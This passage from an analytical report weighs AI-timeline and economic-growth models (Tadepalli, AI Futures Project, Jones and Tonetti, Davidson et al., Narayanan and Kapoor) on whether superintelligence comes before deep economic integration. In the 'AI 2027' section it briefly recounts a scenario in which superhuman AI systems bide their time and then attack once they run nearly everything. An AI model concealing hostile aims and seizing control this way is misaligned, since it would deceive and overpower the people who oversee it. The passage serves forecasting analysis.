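At the central estimate, an explosion saves about four months over a period of nearly four years. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent one could cap efficiency progress, and calculates that cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. In the model, that cut would prevent an explosion, but AI would improve almost as fast as it would without the cut.

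The starting speed matters at least as much. If research ran ten times faster as soon as AI took it over, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, and five doublings would take about four months at either 1.00 or 1.07. One large jump in research speed could therefore make the capability interval short even without an explosion, if superintelligence is not too far away.

### Chips for experiments and training

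The biggest omission from Tadepalli's model is the computing that researchers need for experiments. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. But a company with a million AI researchers can test only as many ideas as it has chips for, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Treating experimental computing as a second input to research raises the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the top of the range. If it were the central figure, r_E would be 0.8, too low for an explosion.

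How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025). Researchers can replace computing quite easily in the estimate that counts all research computing, but not at all in the one that counts only experiments near the scale of the largest models. An AI company could presumably shift toward research that needs fewer large experiments, but nobody knows how much that would help.

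Training time is also missing. A better algorithm produces better AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it. If that takes three months, a one-year interval can contain at most four successive generations.

Two other limits could instead make Tadepalli's model underestimate how much AI speeds up research. The model would treat AI that chose research directions far better than any human as only more efficient at that task, though such AI could greatly reduce the number of experiments a company needs. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after AI replaces the last human researcher, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

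### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, launched in December 2025, covers much of what Tadepalli leaves out, including experiments, growing supplies of chips and full automation. It follows AI through a series of milestones:

- An automated coder can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. As a test, the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
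- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It can do all of the company's AI research.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence, as already defined, comes last.

The test for an automated coder is close to Ajeya Cotra's idea of parity, applied to one department of one company. The model therefore starts with a kind of deep integration, but only within AI research.

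Automated coding speeds up research until the company runs short of chips for experiments. After that, gains depend mostly on choosing better experiments, a skill known as research taste. In December 2025 the project estimated, using inputs from its researcher Eli Lifland, whether better taste alone could keep research accelerating after full automation. In the median case it could not, because each doubling of the speed-up took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, though, each doubling took less time than the last. Like Tadepalli, the project finds that the evidence is consistent with an explosion but does not clearly favour one. Its estimate is based on quality of judgement rather than the cost of computing.

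In this model, if better research taste alone doesn't make progress accelerate, superintelligence is still possible because companies keep adding chips, but it takes longer to arrive.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecast to include the time needed to train a new model before any software improvement can take effect, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also allowed for unforeseen delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between automated coding and AI at the level of top experts.

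### Three ways to date automated coding

The project first estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating the time horizon. This requires a guess about how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a coding staff. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was a task that takes a person one year, while Lifland's own was one that takes 125 years, both at an 80% success rate. Switching from Kokotajlo's median to Lifland's moved the estimated date from October 2028 to December 2029.

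That is a surprisingly small change for a 125-fold difference. Seven doublings separate the two figures, and they would take 31 months if each took four and a half. They take 14 in the model because the doublings speed up. In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Lifland justified the speedup by saying that an AI able to manage a 100-year project would need few new skills for a 500-year one. The idea is plausible, but he has had trouble stating it rigorously, and the date depends heavily on it.

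The August update added a method that uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts automated coding in the spring of 2028. The greatest weakness is the starting point, which comes partly from surveys of AI companies' own staff. If uplift were really 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, automated coding would arrive nearly two years later.

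The third method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The index rises about 15 points a year. Extending this relationship gives the revenue expected when coding is automated. The median estimate for the current growth rate is five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold, because growth is expected to slow.

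The revenue method assumes that customers buy more AI as it gets better. A long adoption lag would break this link, because an AI company could automate its own coding while its customers were still learning to use older models. The method would then predict automated coding too late. The paper acknowledges that revenue also depends on other factors, such as profit margins and the share of computing that serves customers.

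All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they accept that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views. The methods also share one forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error there would affect all three.

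### The project's current forecasts

The project's forecasts moved later, then earlier. *AI 2027* predicted automated coding sooner than the December 2025 model did, partly because it failed to account for software improvements becoming harder to find over time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again, and in it Halstead gave a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

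In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published as a policy proposal in July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not delayed it. On 10 November the project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, so the August dates are later than the ones it now expects. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a deliberate pause would make the real dates later.

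The gap between milestones matters more than their dates in determining whether deep economic integration comes before strongly superhuman AI. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of about ten years or more. In the April update, the gap was one year with Kokotajlo's inputs. Replacing his estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste with Lifland's lower one lengthened the gap to 1.75 years. Much of their disagreement about the gap therefore comes from their different estimates of this rate, which, Lifland told AXRP, researchers have hardly studied in public.

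Subtracting one median date from another will probably overstate the time between two capability milestones. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AI at the level of top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. Both forecasts have a long tail of very late dates, which pushes the later median back more than the earlier one.

Lifland also expects the interval to be shorter if automated coding arrives early. If AI companies automate coding within a year, that will show that each advance takes less computing and research than people feared, and the same should hold for later advances. Early arrival would then make strongly superhuman AI more likely to come before deep integration, both because the interval would be shorter and because firms would have had less time to adopt weaker systems. Kokotajlo is less sure of the connection,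 because if automated coding comes late, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing by then, and the interval could be extremely short.

### AI 2027 as a worked case

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives before AI has spread through the economy. The project considered 2027 one of the most likely years for this to happen, but not the median. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario.

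In the scenario, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would without AI's help. By early 2027 the leading company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated coding. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year of automated coding, while most of the world still works much as before.

Physical industry changes only afterwards. In 2028 AI systems direct the building of robots that build more robots, and by about 2029 they have automated most of the economy. The capability interval is at most a year, while adoption takes about two. Two years would be very fast for the economy as a whole, but still too slow for AI to be deeply integrated before it is strongly superhuman.

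The scenario has two endings. In the one its authors considered more likely, the AI systems can outthink everyone well before they attack, but they wait until 2030, when they run nearly everything and could survive without people. Superintelligence comes before deep integration, but the AI systems still use that integration to secure their position.

In April 2026 the authors judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they put the figure at 70–90%. At 75% of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. They had correctly expected that coding would progress rapidly and that China would lag by about six months. In the scenario China also merges its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened.

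The grades for individual predictions are better evidence of which comes first than the average is. AI companies' revenue, the measure closest to general adoption, was at first at 80% of the predicted pace and later overtook the prediction, as a co-author noted on the blog Second Thoughts. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the explosion, scored just 17%. Taken at face value, this makes integration somewhat likelier to come first than the scenario implies. But the co-author attributes the low score mainly to the team's overestimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began, so the score reveals little about how fast the speed-up has grown since.

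### What has to be automated first

In these models, a short capability interval requires AI to be integrated into AI research, but not into the rest of the economy. The explosion in Tadepalli's model happens with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, and doesn't require banks or hospitals to change anything. An AI company can also adopt its own systems faster than any customer can, because it knows them best, needs nobody's permission for most uses, and can use a model before it goes on sale.

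With the one-year interval from Kokotajlo's April inputs, AI becomes strongly superhuman before it is deeply integrated into the economy on all four of the adoption curves worked out earlier. With Lifland's two-year interval, this happens on three of the curves, and with a ten-year interval, which Lifland does not rule out, it happens on none.

The wider economy still matters because it makes the chips and, at least in part, pays for them. Lifland expects growth in computing to slow sharply in the 2030s if AI has not automated a great deal of work by then. He gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years. His simulations gave 43%, and he raised the figure largely because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the economy in general. He raised the one-year estimate by only four percentage points. The fastest paths to superintelligence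 therefore depend almost entirely on what happens inside AI companies, and slower paths depend more on factories and investment outside them.

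## Growth models of how automation spreads through the economy

Economists who model automation usually divide the whole economy's production into tasks, specify which ones machines perform, and calculate how output changes as machines take over more. Their results differ enormously. In one prominent model, American incomes in 2040 are about 4% above their old trend, while in another, growth becomes infinite within six years. The difference comes from a few assumptions, mainly about how much the tasks still done by humans limit total output and how quickly machines take over those tasks.

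### Weak links

A weak link is a task that machines have not taken over and that limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

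Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model on this idea. Its most important number is σ, which measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, as Tadepalli's σ did for research tasks. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. If it is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

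(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to several shares of the economy.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| A third of the economy | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| Half of the economy | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| 95% of the economy | 111% | 261% | 1,900% |

Jones often says in talks that infinite software would make people just 2% richer, because software is 2% of output. This assumes a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 paper uses 0.3, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that a later version uses 0.2. At either of their preferred values, the gain would be under 1%.

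The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of national income should have grown as it became cheap and plentiful. The share did rise from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Most studies of how easily machines in general replace workers also find values below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than those estimates, because they already include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

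AI could do much of the economy's work even if σ is low. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. AI would be deeply integrated into such an economy despite the modest gain in output.

Weak links also delay large gains until machines have taken over nearly every task, but breaking a single link can do great damage. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

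### Jones and Tonetti's projections

To project future automation, Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines took over tasks in the past. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and rate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. Machines also improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

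In the model, better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which funds more research that improves the machines further. If this continues at the historical pace, growth speeds up very slowly. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones put income per person 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. Jones and Tonetti's earlier estimates of the 2060 gain were 19% in January and 13% in March.

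Their fastest scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", lets machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In the March version, where growth reached nearly 10%, incomes became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Even at 13% a year, the economy takes almost six years to double, so by 2040 it would not have met Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is a doubling within four years.

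These rates of automation are far slower than those in the adoption curves calculated earlier. At a constant 1.7% a year, automating half of the tasks that people still do takes about 41 years. At 4%, roughly the rate in the computer industry, it takes 17 years. The model's rates start at these levels and rise over time.

The model does not show how much of this slowness is an adoption lag, because it assumes that firms switch from people to machines as soon as machines become cheaper. All the delay in the model therefore comes from machines that are not yet good or cheap enough. The 1.7% in the historical data, however, reflects both slow invention and slow adoption, because ChatGPT was instructed to allow for how many producers had actually automated a task. If AI became able to do thousands of office tasks within two years, much of the delay from invention would disappear, but the historical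 average could not show how much delay would remain.

The model's estimates about the past also depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of when firms automated particular tasks. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate based on that judgement, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### What the critics reject

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model's structure but predicts faster automation. It predicts that robots will do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Their examples of work that people will keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blog predicts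 that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any task of this kind that is necessary for growth.

It also goes too far in claiming that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. If energy became the scarce input and σ were low, the shortage would still hold back everything else. But an economy can build power stations faster than it can raise and train people, so this limit would rise faster.

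Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds more basic omissions. In the model, research improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because solving those would be the most profitable. If AI could do everything in a warehouse except pick up soft objects, a working robot hand would become very valuable. The model also has no separate category for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose number grows with investment. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

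Jones's best reply is the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the first successful robot races in the desert. They show how long the last few percent of a task can take to automate, even with billions of dollars spent on it. The example is weaker evidence about AI that learns many tasks at once, because the companies behind those cars had to solve driving largely as a separate problem. The objection to the 1.7% rate is therefore strongest for office work, where one model can serve thousands of occupations, and weakest for work in unpredictable physical settings.

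### Research fields that speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, presents the model in which growth becomes infinite. The model divides research into several fields that form an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

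Two feedback loops counteract the diminishing returns to research that arise as ideas get harder to find. In the technological loop, advances in one research field speed up research in others. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. If the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

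The network matters because progress in one field can speed up progress in another. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software leads to a further 0.6% improvement, after accounting for new ideas getting harder to find, and that chips work the same way. Progress in either field alone would die out, because each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Now suppose that each 1% improvement also produces a 0.5% improvement in the other field. If both fields improve by 1%, they improve by 1.1% in the next round and 1.21% in the one after, so progress accelerates. Models of software alone can therefore miss an explosion that software and hardware would produce together.

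Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics, gives a rough estimate of 50% for the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. Its estimates are about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration therefore depend on factories, which are slower to expand.

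In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the equations reach a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Real growth would hit some limit before then, but only after becoming extremely fast.

The 5% is far below deep integration, so if the simulation is roughly right, AI could become strongly superhuman while people still did almost all the work outside software research. But the 5% is an assumption. The faster adoption curves in this report's earlier example reach 80% within six years, so if firms adopted AI that quickly, they might integrate it deeply during the run-up.

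### Where the two models part

The two models agree on more than their results suggest. Jones and Tonetti also have research that speeds itself up and extra output that pays for more research. They also find that growth explodes when feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and they give an approximate measure of its strength:

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here h is how fast people improve at a given task, x is the automation rate, and g is the growth of total output. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. With h at 0.5% a year, g at 3% and σ at 0.3, this happens when the automation rate is above 1.75%. The historical rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 0.98, so in this model the American economy has been just below the threshold for explosive growth for seventy years. The computer industry's rate of 4% gives a Φ of about 2.1. At a rate slightly above the threshold, growth would take a very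 long time to explode, and even with a Φ of 2 it would take about 40 years.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks could slow growth, but they find that their result still holds as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Both sides therefore think that the speed of automation determines whether bottlenecks hold growth back.

The models differ in how AI research fits into the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas that improves lorries, ovens and AI software in fixed proportions, so in their model AI software cannot get a thousand times better in three years while everything else stays much the same. Davidson and colleagues treat software research as a separate field, which can advance faster than the others and then speed them up.

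They also start from different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti take automation rates from the past and let them rise gradually, while Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already taken over software research and calculate what happens next. Their six years begin only at that point, so somebody who thinks the automation of software research is decades away could accept both the six years and Jones and Tonetti's projections for the 2020s.

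Davidson and colleagues' structure is more useful for judging whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI comes first, because a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI becoming superhuman in a few data centres while the rest of the economy stays the same. Jones and Tonetti's work is better evidence about the economy outside the data centres, where tasks still done by humans could hold back output for decades.

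### Ordinary jobs before research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will transform ordinary work before it takes over research. Part of its case is an estimate that formal research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and other capital accounts for about half. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Companies also capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries, so they have more reason to sell AI that does customers' work.

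Epoch AI also argues that research takes more than reasoning. It went through 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six needed reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others involved things like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI able to do all of that could also do most ordinary jobs, so Epoch AI expects several disruptive waves of automation before AI greatly speeds up science. By then, AI would already be integrated into the economy, and people would have had warning of the speedup.

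The argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which doesn't need tissue samples. Epoch AI replies that researchers also have to manage long projects, use many kinds of software and work with colleagues, and that AI with these skills could replace many office workers. That is probably true, but AI companies would still use such a system for their own research before most customers could adopt it.

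The economic value of a use of AI doesn't determine how much it affects AI progress. If AI companies earned nearly all their income from selling AI for accounting, sales and customer service but used 5% of their computing to automate their own research, that 5% could still determine when superintelligence arrives.

### How integration pays for better AI

Broad automation could nevertheless bring superintelligence sooner by funding its development. Epoch AI expects progress to come mainly from larger computing infrastructure, and customers provide the income to build it as they hand over more work to AI. This is the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model. The adoption lag and the capability interval are therefore linked, because slow adoption may leave AI companies short of money for research.

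The loop is weak in Jones and Tonetti's model because research always receives the same share of output. If output in 2040 is 4% above trend, so is research spending. Actual spending on AI has grown much faster than output because investors have moved money into it from elsewhere. If AI spending is 0.5% of world output, they could increase it twentyfold, to 10%, without the economy growing at all. If spending tripled each year, this would take less than three years. After that, spending could grow quickly only if total output did.

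The capability interval may therefore be short even if AI companies earn little from customers, provided that investors stay confident. But if businesses adopted AI slowly and investors lost patience, AI companies would have to cut their spending on chips. Superintelligence would then come later, which would leave more time to integrate AI into the economy first.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, combines these connections in one system. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI perform more tasks. Automation then raises output, and the model calculates how much of that output investors should put back into AI. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a shortage of some tasks limits the gain from others. But the pace of automation depends on the growth of computing and algorithms rather than on a historical rate, so it can be much faster. GATE assumes that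 investors can foresee the returns, while real investors may invest more cautiously or more eagerly than the model predicts.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

Even if AI could do every office job and every firm wanted it to, there might not be enough chips. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the world's AI chips in late 2026 have the combined computing power of 30 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. This figure is a round guess. Suppose also that half of that computing power serves customers and the rest is used to train new models and run experiments.

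An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, of which perhaps 30%, or 3 × 10¹⁴, are useful in practice. How much computing a human-level AI worker needs is much less certain. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 3 × 10²³ calculations. Spread over 30 years, that is also about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, so on this basis one chip runs one AI worker. A chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so each chip does the work of about 4.4 people. Fifteen million chips would then do the work of 66 million people.

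Perhaps 900 million people worldwide, about a quarter of all workers, do mainly cognitive work. AI would need to replace 720 million of them to do 80% of that work. The last column of the table assumes that the number of AI workers grows fivefold a year, because the stock of chips doubles and software becomes 2.5 times as efficient, the recent rate that Tadepalli uses.

| Computing needed per AI worker | Human workers that today's chips could match | Share of cognitive work | Years until chips suffice for 80% |
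|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 660 million | 73% | Under 0.1 |
| The estimate | 66 million | 7% | 1.5 |
| 10 times the estimate | 6.6 million | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| 100 times the estimate | 0.7 million | 0.07% | 4.3 |

The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computing power AI would need to match a competent professional at most jobs. Current models can use far more of it on a hard problem than on a simple email. But the supply of computing power is growing so fast that each tenfold error in the estimated requirement changes the date by only about 17 months. A chip shortage could delay deep integration by a few years. That delay would be decisive if the capability interval lasts one year, but would hardly matter if it lasts ten.

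How AI companies divide their chips between customers and research also affects whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI comes first. If the companies became convinced that they were close to superintelligence, they might cut the customers' share from a half to a tenth. That would nearly double the computing available for their own research, reduce the number of AI workers by 80%, and delay integration by about a year.

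## The history of earlier technologies and the normal-technology argument

The growth models disagree mainly because they assume different speeds of automation. Past technologies show how fast machines have actually taken over work. Steam engines, electric motors and tractors all took decades to do so, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will too.

### Steam, electricity and tractors

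Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water from an English coal mine by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Yet in 1800 British water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines, and steam caught up only around 1830. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that before 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, more than eighty years after Watt's patent. One reason for the delay was that early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, and engineers needed decades to make them cheap enough for most factories.

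Electric power was also slow to bring economic gains. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half.

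A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. When owners switched to electricity, they at first just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

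Few owners would pull down a profitable mill to get these benefits, so the new layout spread mainly as firms built new plants. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run them. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

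These figures imply much slower adoption than any of the earlier AI curves. A rise from 5% to 50% over twenty years gives a speed k of about 0.15 a year. At that speed, adoption would take 24 years to rise from 10% to 80%, compared with seven years on the slowest of the earlier curves.

Tractors took about as long to replace horses and mules on American farms. In 1920, farms had around 250,000 tractors and some 25 million horses and mules. By 1950 there were 3.4 million tractors, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. Early tractors could pull a plough but could not work between rows of growing maize or cotton, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. In 1924, International Harvester began selling a tractor that could do both jobs.

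The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri tested whether farmers had been slow to see the advantages of tractors. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), they built a model in which farmers switch to tractors as soon as it pays, and the model still reproduced the slow spread. Tractors improved gradually, and farm wages were low in the 1930s, so keeping horses made sense for longer than it seems in hindsight. This complicates forecasts based on history, because some of what looks like slow adoption was slow improvement. If that is also true of AI, the adoption lag after AI reaches human level could be much shorter than the decades in the historical record.

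### Measured lags and the J-curve

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags on a much larger scale in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The 45-year average measures the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so it should not be used as an estimate of AI's adoption lag. Deep integration takes longer, because most organisations must come to depend on the technology. On the other hand, the average includes many poor countries that received technologies long after the leaders did, which raises it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the delay before technologies arrive has shrunk in poor countries relative to rich ones, while the gap in how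 intensively the two groups use them has grown. A technology can therefore reach every country quickly and still be little used in most of them.

Even after adoption begins, productivity gains may not appear for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth 100 a year. The firm takes ten of them off their normal work for three years to redesign its procedures around a new technology, and output falls to 90 a year. When they return, the new procedures raise output to 120 a year. The firm loses 30 in output during the redesign and recovers it in the next eighteen months.

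Official statistics would show productivity falling by 10% and then rising by a third. The ten employees were producing better procedures and trained colleagues all along, but national accounts mostly leave such assets out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting computer-related assets of this kind would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9%.

Weak productivity figures therefore can't show that AI is failing, because we would expect them whether firms were reorganising or AI was of little use to them. To find out which is true, we would have to look inside firms to see whether they are redesigning their work.

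### The four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to matter as much. They claim that AI affects the economy only after passing through four stages, each with its own speed limit, so transformation takes decades.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers build more capable models | Computing, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
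| Applications | Firms turn models into products | Reliability, and the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People and teams start using the products | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Regulation, and the need for many parties to act together |

In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan used programming as an example. Large language models are the method, and a code editor with AI built in is the application. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation might eventually lead to extremely personalised software.

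The argument depends mainly on the limit on applications. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because no company could safely put thousands of cars that drove poorly on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules keep many records from AI companies, so AI would have to learn separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm.

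For early adoption, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adaptation can take longest because no single firm controls it. In a 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

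### Uses where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do serious harm. In earlier research, they compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of model behind modern chatbots.

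One reason is that testers cannot foresee every way a complex model might fail. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

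Regulators and customers also punish companies that move too fast. Waymo was cautious and became the leader among self-driving car companies. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause both failures.

This is good evidence about hospitals, courts and roads, but weak evidence about the rest of the economy. A firm that uses AI for bookkeeping or advertising risks far less than a hospital does, and AI could do 80% of cognitive work while people kept most of the dangerous decisions. Even dangerous fields contain a lot of routine work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most doctors who use AI use it for tasks such as transcribing notes, which they offer as evidence that adoption is less reckless than it sounds. It also shows that AI can take over a large part of a doctor's office work long before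 anyone trusts it with a diagnosis.

### Why they reject a fast takeoff

On this view, a sudden advance in methods would not cause a sudden change in the economy, because the other three stages would still take time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automated work gets cheaper and so makes up less of the economy, while people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. AI that could do every job of 2025 might therefore leave plenty of jobs for people in 2045.

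They also doubt that AI research can speed itself up enough to produce superintelligence. AI researchers tend to work on the same fashionable ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, now the basis of modern AI. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Most importantly, however good the software becomes, new knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, which society will not and should not allow AI companies to expand at will.

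Last, they argue that people owe their power to their tools, including AI, so superintelligence should be judged by comparing AI alone with people using AI. They expect AI alone to have little advantage outside games and a few tasks that need extreme speed. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

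Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Experiments on people slow medicine, but AI research is done mostly on computers. The citation study describes the trouble human scientists have noticing one another's work, which a company running a million AI researchers might not have.

Narayanan and Kapoor also address a different question, because they compare AI with people using AI, while the definition used so far compares it with the best humans. They acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If the same became true of engineering and law, people with AI would perform as well as AI alone, but only because they deferred to it. That AI would be strongly superhuman by the definition used so far. Someone could therefore accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about superintelligence and still expect strongly superhuman AI.

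### What people would do

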